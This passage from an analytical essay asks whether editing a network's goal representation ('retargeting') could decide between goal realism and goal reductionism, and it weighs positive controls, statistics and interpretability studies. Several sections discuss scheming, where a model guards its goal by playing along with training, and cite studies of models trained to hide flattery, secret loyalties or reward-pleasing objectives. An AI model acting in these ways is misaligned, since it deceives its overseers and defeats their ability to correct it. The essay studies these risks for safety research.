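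This seems a fair rule for goal slots as well, although the possibility is now less remote than in 1990. In Othello-GPT, researchers can change the network's record of one square by editing along that square's own direction, and nobody could have seen this by looking at the weights. A realist can cite Othello-GPT as a reason to keep looking for a goal slot after a failure, but not as evidence that one exists, because the network's record represents a board rather than a goal.

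Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a different objection, that a belief can cause something without having its own part of the network. She compared beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the gene's chemical structure may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, went further and built a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in it even though that representation is distributed. Ramsey replied that none of the network's features was both truly discrete and truly distributed.

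A realist about an AI's goals could adopt Egan's position that the goal is a real cause whether or not the network has a slot for it. That position is coherent, but very little could refute it. Egan's own example of what would count against explaining behaviour by beliefs is a robot that Martian scientists operate by remote control. Failed edits wouldn't refute this position, but realists who adopt it have given up the claim that the network has a slot.

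### What realists lose without a clean slot

The counting argument for scheming is weakened most. If a model has a clean slot for its goal, the same competent engine serves every goal, so it makes some sense to count goals. Suppose 1,000 possible goals would make a model scheme and 10 would not. If training is equally likely to put any of them in the slot, the chance of a schemer is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. Now suppose there is no slot, each goal needs its own skills and habits, and training is a thousand times less likely to build the set needed for any particular scheming goal than for any particular non-scheming one. The chance falls to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, although the number of goals is the same. The chance of a schemer therefore depends on how easily training produces each combination of goal, skills and habits, which we can't learn by counting goals.

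Some repaired versions of the argument depend even more explicitly on a goal slot. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay imagines a program that contains the words "The goal is" and then reads whatever random data comes next in memory. This program is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness, and nearly all the goals it could get are bad. But the argument works only if the random data affects the goal and nothing else. In his version, in another comment, Wentworth argues that training should produce goal slots for the same reason that it produces networks that generalise. Strong evidence that networks lack slots would count against both versions.

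A retreat also weakens the case that a schemer could protect its goal by playing along with training. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, a part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes the idea that the goal "crystallizes". On this view, once the model is aiming at reward, for its own sake or as a means to something else, further training puts no pressure on the goal to change and only improves the engine that pursues it. He notes that this argument makes most sense if the goal and the engine are quite separable.

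Realists still have a lot to worry about if goal-directedness is messy, since messy systems can seek power too. Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument survives in some form, although it is harder to say what the many "ways" of becoming a schemer are. He also has arguments based on the path training takes, which don't depend on counting goals. Readers who reject the principle of indifference have less to give up, because they never accepted arguments that rely on counting goals.

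### Three ordinary replies to a success

A reductionist can say that a successful edit changed a belief, strengthened a reflex or exploited an artefact, such as a hidden pathway. Each reply fits at least one real or planted case. For instance, the grafts in the Craftax agent may well have strengthened reflexes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of a method for extracting features from networks, cautions more generally that although an edit does cause the change in behaviour, this doesn't confirm any account of what the unedited network was computing.

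These replies also imply predictions that an engineer can check with the earlier tests: moving the loading bay, watching whether the robot prepares for its new goal, and clamping the later layers. If the edit passes these tests, a reductionist who still says "it must be an artefact" is in the same position as the realist who says the slot must be somewhere.

A large enough set of habits can imitate a goal in any finite number of tests, so someone could always explain a success by adding more habits. But the explanation gets worse as the successes become more varied. Suppose the robot must choose among three exits at each of 50 junctions, and one small edit makes it choose correctly at all of them for a destination it never had in training. If the edit had changed 50 unrelated habits at random, the chance of this would be

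$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{50} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-24}$$

If an edit sends the robot to a destination that wasn't in its training, something must be coordinating the robot's choices. A reductionist can say that the habits all depend on one stored variable, but if that variable represents the destination and accepts new ones, it does what the realist's slot is supposed to do, at least for places. The argument is much weaker for a destination from training, because the robot could have learned a separate bundle of habits for each familiar place, and the edit could have switched bundles.

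### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope have a deeper reply, which applies even if a network has an explicit inner objective. They imagine a system that plans a hospital's operations. A language model writes N plans, a classifier estimates the odds that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its inner objective is easy to find and state. But they argue that "minimise the odds of a lawsuit" may be a poor description of what the whole system does, because its choices also depend on which plans the language model tends to write.

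Suppose one in a million of the model's plans involves blackmailing a patient. With N = 100, the chance that any of the candidates involves blackmail is about 1 in 10,000. The system will almost never choose such a plan, even if the classifier would give it a perfect score.

A much larger N would include some blackmail plans, but Belrose and Pope doubt that the classifier would rate them highest. The classifier has learned simple features that separate safe plans from risky ones in past records, such as mentions of checking and cleaning. A larger search would therefore find plans that exploit those features. The system might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. That plan would score very well on the system's inner objective, but we wouldn't describe the system as trying to avoid lawsuits.

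Suppose an engineer retargets the planner by replacing its lawsuit classifier with one that predicts how long patients will stay, and the hospital's plans shift towards shorter stays. The edit is compact and doesn't change the language model, so the planner has something like a goal slot. A reductionist can accept all of this and still deny that the slot holds the system's goal.

The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from one of its parts, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss a retargeting experiment that succeeds on demanding tests. If an edited robot finds new routes, fetches key cards and follows the loading bay when it moves, then "get to the loading bay" describes what the whole robot does in those situations. By Belrose and Pope's own account, the hospital planner would be unlikely to pass comparable tests, since a hard search would exploit the new classifier's mistakes.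 Passing them is therefore evidence that the robot isn't built like the planner, although its behaviour could still differ from the inner goal in situations nobody tried.

They anticipate the objection that a real inner optimiser would be more sophisticated. They reply that it would still use scores to select among internal computations, and that any further bias in how it selected them would separate its behaviour even more from the inner objective. It isn't clear why a bias would have to have this effect. A generator that had learned to propose plans suited to the objective would bring the behaviour closer to it.

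### Could any success count against reductionism?

Belrose and Pope say that goal realism fails even for AIs with explicit internal goals and search procedures, so it is hard to see what an experimenter could find inside a network that would change their minds. They criticise goal realism for leading to "unfalsifiable speculation", but this part of their own view may be open to the same criticism.

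In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich notices a similar feature of instrumentalism about belief, the view that we ascribe beliefs because it helps us predict behaviour. If instrumentalism is right, no discovery about a creature's inner workings could show that it lacks beliefs, as long as it behaves the right way. Likewise, if "goal" is only a name for a pattern of behaviour, no discovery about a network's inner workings could show that its goal is something more.

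Reductionism, as Belrose and Pope present it, is partly a decision about how to use the word "goal", which a successful retargeting can't refute. But it also claims that networks' behaviour comes from learned heuristics and that training is unlikely to produce goal slots. A successful retargeting can count against both claims.

Wentworth separates the two in a similar way in his comment on the essay. He points out that a reductionist in the general philosophical sense could reduce goals to some internal mechanism instead of to behaviour. One of the essay's authors referred him to the argument in a footnote that behaviour is more basic, because a goal can't change without some possible change in behaviour. Wentworth still disagreed, but called it at least a decent argument.

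The footnote doesn't settle the matter, as the example of a thermostat shows. Any change to a thermostat's setting would change its behaviour in some possible room, but the setting still explains why the heating comes on at 18 degrees and not at 15. A goal slot could be related to a network's behaviour in the same way.

Wentworth also objects to the claim that training a whole network at once makes separate parts unlikely. Evolution shaped whole organisms, he says, yet they turned out very modular. He takes the planner example to show that an inner goal may not correspond neatly to anything in the world. He accepts this, but expects training to push inner goals towards roughly matching natural structures. The two sides could therefore measure whether a rewritten goal keeps tracking the real thing as the search gets more powerful, or begins to track flaws in an internal score.

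But his position is also hard to test on today's systems. He thinks the essay's overall point about goals is probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, and he doubts, with low confidence, that current architectures favour internal general-purpose search. He would expect an edit to a language model to fail, so a failure should barely change his mind. A successful edit would be surprising on either view.

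### Limits of tests that look inside

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, gives both sides reasons to distrust tests of this kind. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained linear and nonlinear probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that goals are not directly encoded, because so many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

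That conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two kinds of network behave differently, the difference must be in the weights. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have revealed it. The failure therefore shows a limit of the probes, a possibility Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. Sorting points into two classes is also a very minimal goal.

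The experiment also tests whether different networks share a code, whereas retargeting tests whether one network has a part that can be rewritten. A thousand robots could each have a working goal slot in a different place, and a probe that compared their weights might still find nothing. Ramsey and colleagues had made a related point, that the many networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. A realist who makes this reply should accept that finding a slot in one network may be little help in finding it in the next.

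Two of their other points bear more directly on retargeting. One is that the environment helps to define a goal. They imagine a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An engineer who wrote "something yellow" into a network would retarget it to cheese in one maze and to lemons in another.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose neurons track progress through a task, so the animals can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A network that worked this way would have no explicit representation of a goal to edit. An edit could still seem to change its goal, because changing its record of progress would send it to a different object. This may have happened to the agent that switched from the blue key to the green one.

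### What each side should say beforehand

A result can count against a view only if its supporters have said what they expect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks three things of a falsifiable claim about a network's internals: a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current interpretations fall short, partly because the same edit often has different effects on similar inputs. For a retargeting experiment, the two sides would have to answer questions like these in advance:

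| Question | Goal realist | Goal reductionist |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks? | Those that should have a slot, and whether current language models are among them | Those that should not have one |
| How large an edit? | The largest share of the network that would still count as a slot | The smallest share that a change of goal should require |
| Which goals? | The kinds of goal the slot should accept, including some absent from training | The new goals that existing habits could not cover |
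| How much skill? | How much the network should keep after the edit | How much it should lose |
| Which rival explanations? | What a new goal should do that a false belief would not | Which tests would be enough to rule out a belief, a reflex or an artefact |

The wording of the claim matters too. *What Would Falsify It?* distinguishes information present in a network, information a method credits with an effect, information at a site where an experimenter's intervention changes the output, and information the network uses. A realist who predicts that the network uses a goal shouldn't count a good probe result as confirmation. A reductionist who accepts that a goal is present but denies that the network uses it should say what would count as using it. Both could adopt Abel and Ho's suggestion that goals control behaviour rationally and combine with one another. For example, someone who wants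 to run a marathon and avoid injury will run it differently from someone who only wants to run it.

Both sides also need to agree beforehand on how to describe the new goal. Otherwise, either side can later pick a description that suits it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. These include that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, which language-model agents are unlikely to do.

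Leaving the word "goal" out of the final verdict would help. Stich came to suspect that the claim "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. When an old theory turns out to be badly wrong about something, there may be no fact about whether the thing doesn't exist or was only misdescribed. A partial retargeting could lead to the same stalemate, with one side calling the edited part a goal and the other calling it a shared trigger for habits. Both sides could still agree that editing 1% of the weights redirected the robot to 12 of 20 new destinations.

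Finally, each side should say how probable it thinks a slot is. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a slot was 60% if realism is true and 10% if reductionism is true, which gave a success a ratio of 6 and a failure a ratio of 0.48 (at a sensitivity of 0.95). Suppose that after a failure the realist says that goals are usually too messy for a slot, and lowers the 60% to 15%. The failure then has a ratio of 0.95, so it barely counts against realism. But the ratio for a success drops to 1.5, so if another laboratory redirects the same robot next year, that result will be only weak evidence for realism.

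## What would make a failed retargeting strong evidence for goal reductionism?

A failed retargeting would be strong evidence against a goal slot if the same method had already found nearly every slot researchers planted in similar networks. It would be strong evidence for goal reductionism only if goal realists had also predicted a slot in that network. None of the failed edits described so far meets both conditions.

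### How brain-stimulation researchers grade their failures

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), researchers hold a coil against someone's head, and its magnetic pulses briefly alter activity in the brain underneath. If stimulating a region changes how people perform a task, the region probably contributes to that task. When nothing changes, researchers have often dismissed the result because any of the many TMS settings could be to blame. de Graaf and Sack (2011), in *Null results in TMS*, argued against this habit. Brain scans show which regions are active during a task. TMS is supposed to show which of those regions the task needs, but it can't if researchers count only positive results.

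They gave three reasons for doubting a null result. The stimulation may have missed the right spot, it may have been too weak to affect the neurons, or the experiment may have been too small. Failed retargeting has the same three problems. Seven years later, de Graaf and Sack (2018), in *When and How to Interpret Null Results in NIBS*, turned these doubts into three levels of evidence, which translate roughly as follows:

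| Level | Brain stimulation | A retargeting equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| C | Researchers place the coil by a general landmark and don't check that it affected the brain | The experimenter picks a layer by convention and doesn't check that the method works on anything |
| B | Researchers locate the region in each person, or check that they reached it, and a large enough experiment shows a clear absence of effect | The experimenter has separate evidence about where the goal would be, or shows that the method can change something there, and runs enough episodes |
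| A | Researchers do both, and the check shows that the stimulation changed brain activity or behaviour | The experimenter does both, and the same method successfully rewrites something else in the same network |

Accurate coil placement makes an effect much easier to detect. In an earlier comparison that de Graaf and Sack cite, researchers needed 47 participants to detect an effect when they used a landmark on the scalp to place the coil, and only 5 when they used scans of each person's brain activity.

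The best check is a second condition in which the same stimulation ought to work. De Graaf and colleagues stimulated the frontal cortex of people looking at an image that switches between two appearances. The stimulation changed what people saw when they were trying to control the switching, but not when they watched passively. The null result for passive viewing is more convincing because the same stimulation clearly had an effect in the other condition. *Concurrent frontal and parietal network TMS for modulating attention* uses this reasoning to give its own null results level A, because the stimulation affected how people directed their attention in space but not their alertness or executive control.

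Similarly, an engineer could use the same kind of edit to change the delivery robot's belief about where the dock is. If the robot then goes to the false location, the method can rewrite at least one thing the robot navigates by. That makes a failure to rewrite its goal more informative, though goals might still be encoded differently from beliefs.

### A claim with limits

Even a level A result is about only one region of the brain. The claim drawn from a failed retargeting should be similarly limited, for example that certain sites contain no slot of a certain size in a certain class of codes. For the robot, the engineer might claim that no edit to 64 or fewer directions in a single layer, using the same linear code in every building, makes it reach new destinations even half as often as it reaches its dock.

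Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, show why the sites matter. They studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Their simulated scene allowed ten tasks, so the model could identify the right one only from the instruction. Between layers 12 and 20, they either added fixed vectors or patched activations once, before the model began to choose a movement. These edits redirected the arm in 0 of 158 attempts. Adding fixed vectors to the words of the instruction at layer 8 redirected it in 12 of 18 attempts, and patching every token of every movement at layer 24 did so in 15 of 18.

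The single patches failed because OpenVLA describes each movement with several tokens, one after another, and the later tokens could still draw on the original instruction. A patch at layer 16 shifted the first part of the movement 95% of the way towards the other task, but shifted five other parts by 4% at most. The 158 failures are evidence that edits of these kinds don't work at these layers, but they don't support the false claim that OpenVLA has no goal that an edit can change.

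### Positive controls from agents with a goal input

A positive control is a run of the same test on a network known to contain what the test looks for. OpenVLA is a convenient network for this because it receives its goal as text. Retargeting it succeeded between 0% and 83% of the time, depending on the edit. A team that had tried only the unsuccessful edits would have learned that its method couldn't detect even a goal supplied from outside, so a failure with the same method on a similar network would be weak evidence for goal reductionism.

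Success on OpenVLA also doesn't show that the method could find a goal that training had fixed in the weights. The layer 8 edit changes the model's record of the instruction, which is close to giving it a different instruction. The layer 24 patch copies activations from a run with the other instruction, at a point when the model has nearly finished computing its movement.

An engineer could make a harder control from an agent of this kind. Suppose the first layer of a robot's network computes

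$$Wx + Ug + b$$

where x is the camera image, g is the goal input, and W, U and b are weights. The engineer trains the robot on many goals, then removes the goal input and replaces b with

$$b' = b + U g_{\text{dock}}$$

The new robot always heads for its dock, exactly as the original did when its goal input was "dock", but its goal is now in its weights. The engineer knows that adding U(g_bay − g_dock) to b′ would send it to the loading bay. A second team, not told where the slot is, could then try to find it. Their task would still be easier than the real problem in one respect, because the network was trained on many goals, which favors keeping the goal separate from the skills.

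Researchers could also vary how noisy the planted slot is. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives navigation agents an exact description of their goal, based on shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks, and adds increasing amounts of noise to it. The paper tests whether better descriptions produce better agents, but the same agents could also show how quickly an editing method stops working as the slot gets noisier.

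### Positive controls from networks with known circuits

Tracr produces transformers, the type of network behind language models, with known internal algorithms. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use these networks as the basis for more realistic ones. They train a transformer so that its internal steps match those of a known algorithm and parts outside the known circuit don't affect its output. Researchers can also add a known part to an existing language model, as Liu and Chen did with hidden pathways.

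Researchers could plant a goal slot by writing a navigation algorithm with a variable called "destination" and training a network to match it. They could also train a network to match an algorithm that has no such variable, only a long list of rules for particular junctions. Running the test on networks of the second kind would measure its false-positive rate. That rate is hard to measure with agents whose inner workings are unknown.

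Finding all the planted slots would show that a method can find the kinds of slots its designers thought of, but trained networks may store goals in ways nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A researcher planting an addition circuit would probably have chosen something more like the method children learn at school.

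### Positive controls from language models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator tried to work out what each model was hiding. Tools for examining a model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

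A method's sensitivity can depend on how a model was trained, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways to have quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They then trained other models to imitate the first models' answers. One tool, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. A method's sensitivity on models trained in one way may therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity on models trained in another.

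Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models from this kind of study and found that one common tool revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Damaged controls could therefore make a method look worse than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations that would make the behaviour easier to find.

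A more basic problem with goal slots is that researchers know what these models do but not whether they have a slot. One of the quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* is mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters, which is almost exactly what reductionists mean by a context-triggered habit. If an edit failed to retarget that model, researchers could not tell whether the method had missed a slot or the model had none.

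A model with a hidden objective is a better candidate. Szablewski and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which teams discovered that a model was secretly trying to please the system that scored its answers. If an edit made such a model pursue a different objective with equal skill, the method would have worked on a goal that a language model had acquired in training. Success on such a model would be more relevant to the dispute over scheming than success on a compiled network, but a failure would be harder to interpret.

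### What 60 planted slots would show

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose researchers plant 60 slots and their method finds all of them. Its miss rate, m, might not be zero, because a method that misses a few slots could still find 60 in a row by luck. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 0.05$$

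If the false-positive rate is also 5%, a failure on a new network favours "no slot" by at least

$$\frac{1-0.05}{0.05} = 19 \text{ to } 1$$

so someone who started at 50% confidence in a slot would end at 5%. The miss rate matters far more here than the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 20%, the ratio would still be 16 to 1.

But the calculation assumes that a natural slot would be as easy to find as a planted one. Suppose there is an even chance that natural slots are unlike the planted ones, and that the method finds only 30% of slots of that unfamiliar kind. The miss rate becomes

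$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.375$$

and the ratio falls to 0.95/0.375, or about 2.5 to 1. The same person would end at 28%.

Planting more slots of the same kind would hardly help. If the method found all 600 planted slots, the ratio would rise only to 2.7, because nearly all of the remaining miss rate comes from unfamiliar slots. If the chance that a natural slot is unfamiliar fell from 50% to 10%, the ratio would rise to 8.

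The 60 slots also need to be varied. Suppose researchers made them with only six training methods, ten slots each, and an editing method finds either all or none of the slots from a given training method. The 60 successes then count as only six independent successes, the upper bound on the miss rate is 39%, and the ratio is only 2.4 to 1 even if natural slots resemble planted ones. This is one reason to test interpretability tools on models made in many different ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend.

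### Ruling out an effect large enough to matter

A sensitive method can still give an uninformative result if the experiment on the new network is too small. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), from research on emotion and sound, warns that such a finding can be "a negative result about nothing at all". It describes an analysis that passed its positive controls but had only 30 trials per person, too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

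The remedy is to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Suppose realists and reductionists agree that an edit must raise the robot's arrivals at the loading bay by at least 10 percentage points to count as a partial success. In the usual form of the test, the engineer concludes there is no effect that large if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. For retargeting, only the upper limit matters, because a fall in arrivals wouldn't be evidence of a slot.

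Say the robot reaches the bay in 15 of 300 episodes without the edit and 18 of 300 with it. The upper limit is

$$0.01 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.05(0.95)+0.06(0.94)}{300}} \approx 0.04$$

so the engineer can rule out a rise of 10 points. In the earlier example of 3 arrivals in 60 episodes and 7 in 60, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 15 points. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger experiment shows that the edit does very little.

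Researchers sometimes report this limit on their own results. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which tests ways of helping AI agents recover when their tools fail, includes six control comparisons with differences of less than 3 percentage points. Those comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 17 to 23 points or more, and the paper warns against reading them as showing no difference. The results for most of the OpenVLA edits have the same weakness. Srivastava and Aqlan point out that 0 successes in 18 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 18%.

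An edit can change a language model's probabilities without changing the text it produces. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore does not treat an effect of exactly zero on the text as evidence of equivalence, and uses the probabilities instead.

A Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for the data, is another way to measure support for "no effect". In *Assessing the Functional Role of Frontal Eye Fields*, a TMS study of eye movements, Bayes factors favoured no effect of stimulation by between 11 and 26 to 1. But as de Graaf and Sack point out, this calculation assumes that the experiment was sound. If the coil had been in the wrong place, more data would have produced a larger Bayes factor for "no effect" without showing whether stimulating the right place has an effect.

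### A broad search that can still fail

Additive steering and weight grafts would be sensible methods to combine, because the first adds a vector to the activations and the second changes the weights, so they could fail for different reasons. If each method missed ten of 100 planted slots but they shared only one miss, using both would cut the miss rate from 10% to 1%.

Each extra method also adds a chance of a false positive. Twenty independent methods with a false-positive rate of 5% each would produce at least one false success in 64% of networks without a slot. If all twenty failed, and together they missed only 5% of slots, the failure would favour "no slot" by 0.36/0.05, or about 7 to 1. A single method with the same 5% error rates would give 19 to 1. A mapping flexible enough to fit any network would always succeed, so the experiment could never provide evidence against a slot.

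As with the choice of strength, the engineer should choose the edit in one set of buildings and test it in another. *What Would Falsify It?* goes further and says that if researchers try one method after another until something works, that success isn't evidence. This seems too strict if the successful edit then passes a new test that wasn't used to choose it.

The whole search should also be run on networks without slots, because a flaw in a test can go unnoticed until something absurd passes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common test of simplified physical models, in which a model must predict its own future. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A careless test of retargeting could have a similar flaw. For example, if the loading bay lies on the robot's usual route to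 its dock, an edit that only makes the robot stop early might pass.

### From "no slot" to reductionism

Even proof that a network has no slot may not be strong evidence for reductionism. In the earlier illustration, the probability of a slot was 60% if realism is true and 10% if reductionism is true. Certainty that there is no slot would then favour reductionism by only

$$\frac{1-0.1}{1-0.6} = 2.25 \text{ to } 1$$

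because realists already gave a 40% chance to finding none. The 19-to-1 test above would give a ratio of 2.1, and the 2.5-to-1 version would give 1.5. If realists had instead put the probability of a slot at 95%, a failure on the 19-to-1 test would favour reductionism by about 9 to 1. No improvement in the experiment can make up for a realist prediction that was weak to begin with.

Repeating the experiment on the same network doesn't remove this limit either. Reductionists can get stronger evidence by testing what their own view predicts. If behaviour comes from many context-triggered heuristics, edits should work only in the contexts they came from, different situations should need different edits, and new goals should need new skills. A network with a clean slot would be unlikely to show any of these patterns. The first two also require some edits to work, which helps address the main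 weakness of a failure, that the edit may have been too weak to do anything. This can't be true of an edit that redirects the robot in one building but not in another.

### Edits that work only where they came from

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested models that control robot arms. They recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. In simulation, one model followed the recorded movement 99.6% of the time, but two others did so only slightly more than half the time. They then repeated the edit on a real arm after moving the original object by 10–15 cm. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, whereas without the edit it went to the new one. The copied activations seem to have specified a movement to a particular place rather than a goal such as "pick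 up the toy".

Reductionists should expect this result, but it supports their view less than it seems to. The edit overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer module that produces the movements. Copying activations so close to the output would probably replay a movement even in a network with a working goal slot further back. The same study found that, when the model had no instruction, an edit at the instruction's position could restore the right choice of task in four of five models. Random edits and edits from the wrong task failed. A fairer test of the reductionist prediction would make edits where a slot is most likely and check whether those edits also depend on context.

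### Separate edits for separate situations

To test the second prediction, an engineer could find the edit at each of ten junctions that best sends the robot towards the loading bay, then try each edit at all ten junctions. If the robot has a goal slot, most of the 100 combinations should succeed. If it has separate habits, the successes should mostly be the ten cases in which an edit is tried at the junction where it was found, plus a few at junctions that look alike.

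Similarly, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a persistent finding that when researchers edit a fact in a language model, the model's answers about related facts don't change to match. Goals could be different from facts in this respect.

A realist could object that an edit made at one junction will contain irrelevant details of that junction, and so might fail at other junctions even if there is a slot. The engineer can check this by running the same grid on the robot whose goal is hidden in b′. If edits transfer between junctions in that robot but not in the ordinary one, the method of making edits isn't the cause of the failure.

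### New goals that need new skills

To test the third prediction, the engineer should choose a skill that the robot already uses on the way to its dock, such as taking a lift. The engineer then gives the robot the new goal, by an edit or a little training, and puts the loading bay on another floor. A robot with a general goal-achieving engine should take the lift straight away. If its skill is tied to the dock, it will have to learn to use the lift again. A simple measure is

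$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{episodes needed to learn the lift for the new goal}}{\text{episodes needed by a similar robot that has never used a lift}}$$

A saving close to 1 would favour an engine, and a saving close to 0 would favour separate habits. For example, suppose a similar robot needs 1,000 episodes. The saving is 0.95 if the edited robot needs 50, and 0.1 if it needs 900.

Some results from robot arms suggest that the models controlling them rely on habits. Srivastava and Aqlan gave OpenVLA instructions that combined familiar elements in new ways, and in 5 of 24 attempts it carried out a similar task from its training instead. For instance, when the instruction named the cream cheese, it put the bowl on the stove. Grant, Zhao and Wang cite other research in which success fell to about zero when the instructions were for untrained tasks. But a model can fail in this way because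 it misunderstands the new instruction, even if it has the skills to carry it out. These models also learned by imitating demonstrations of a small set of tasks, which did little to encourage skills that work for any goal.

### How much these predictions could add

Suppose each of the three patterns has a 70% chance of appearing if reductionism is true and a 20% chance if realism is true. Finding one would favour reductionism by 3.5 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 from proving that there is no slot. Finding all three would favour it by about 43 to 1 if they were independent, but the true figure is probably lower because a network with context-bound edits is also likely to need separate edits for separate situations. It would be lower still for realists who expect goals to be messy, because they would give these patterns more than a 20% chance.

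The test could also count against reductionism. If most of the 100 combinations in the grid succeeded, the result would favour realism by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, on the same numbers.
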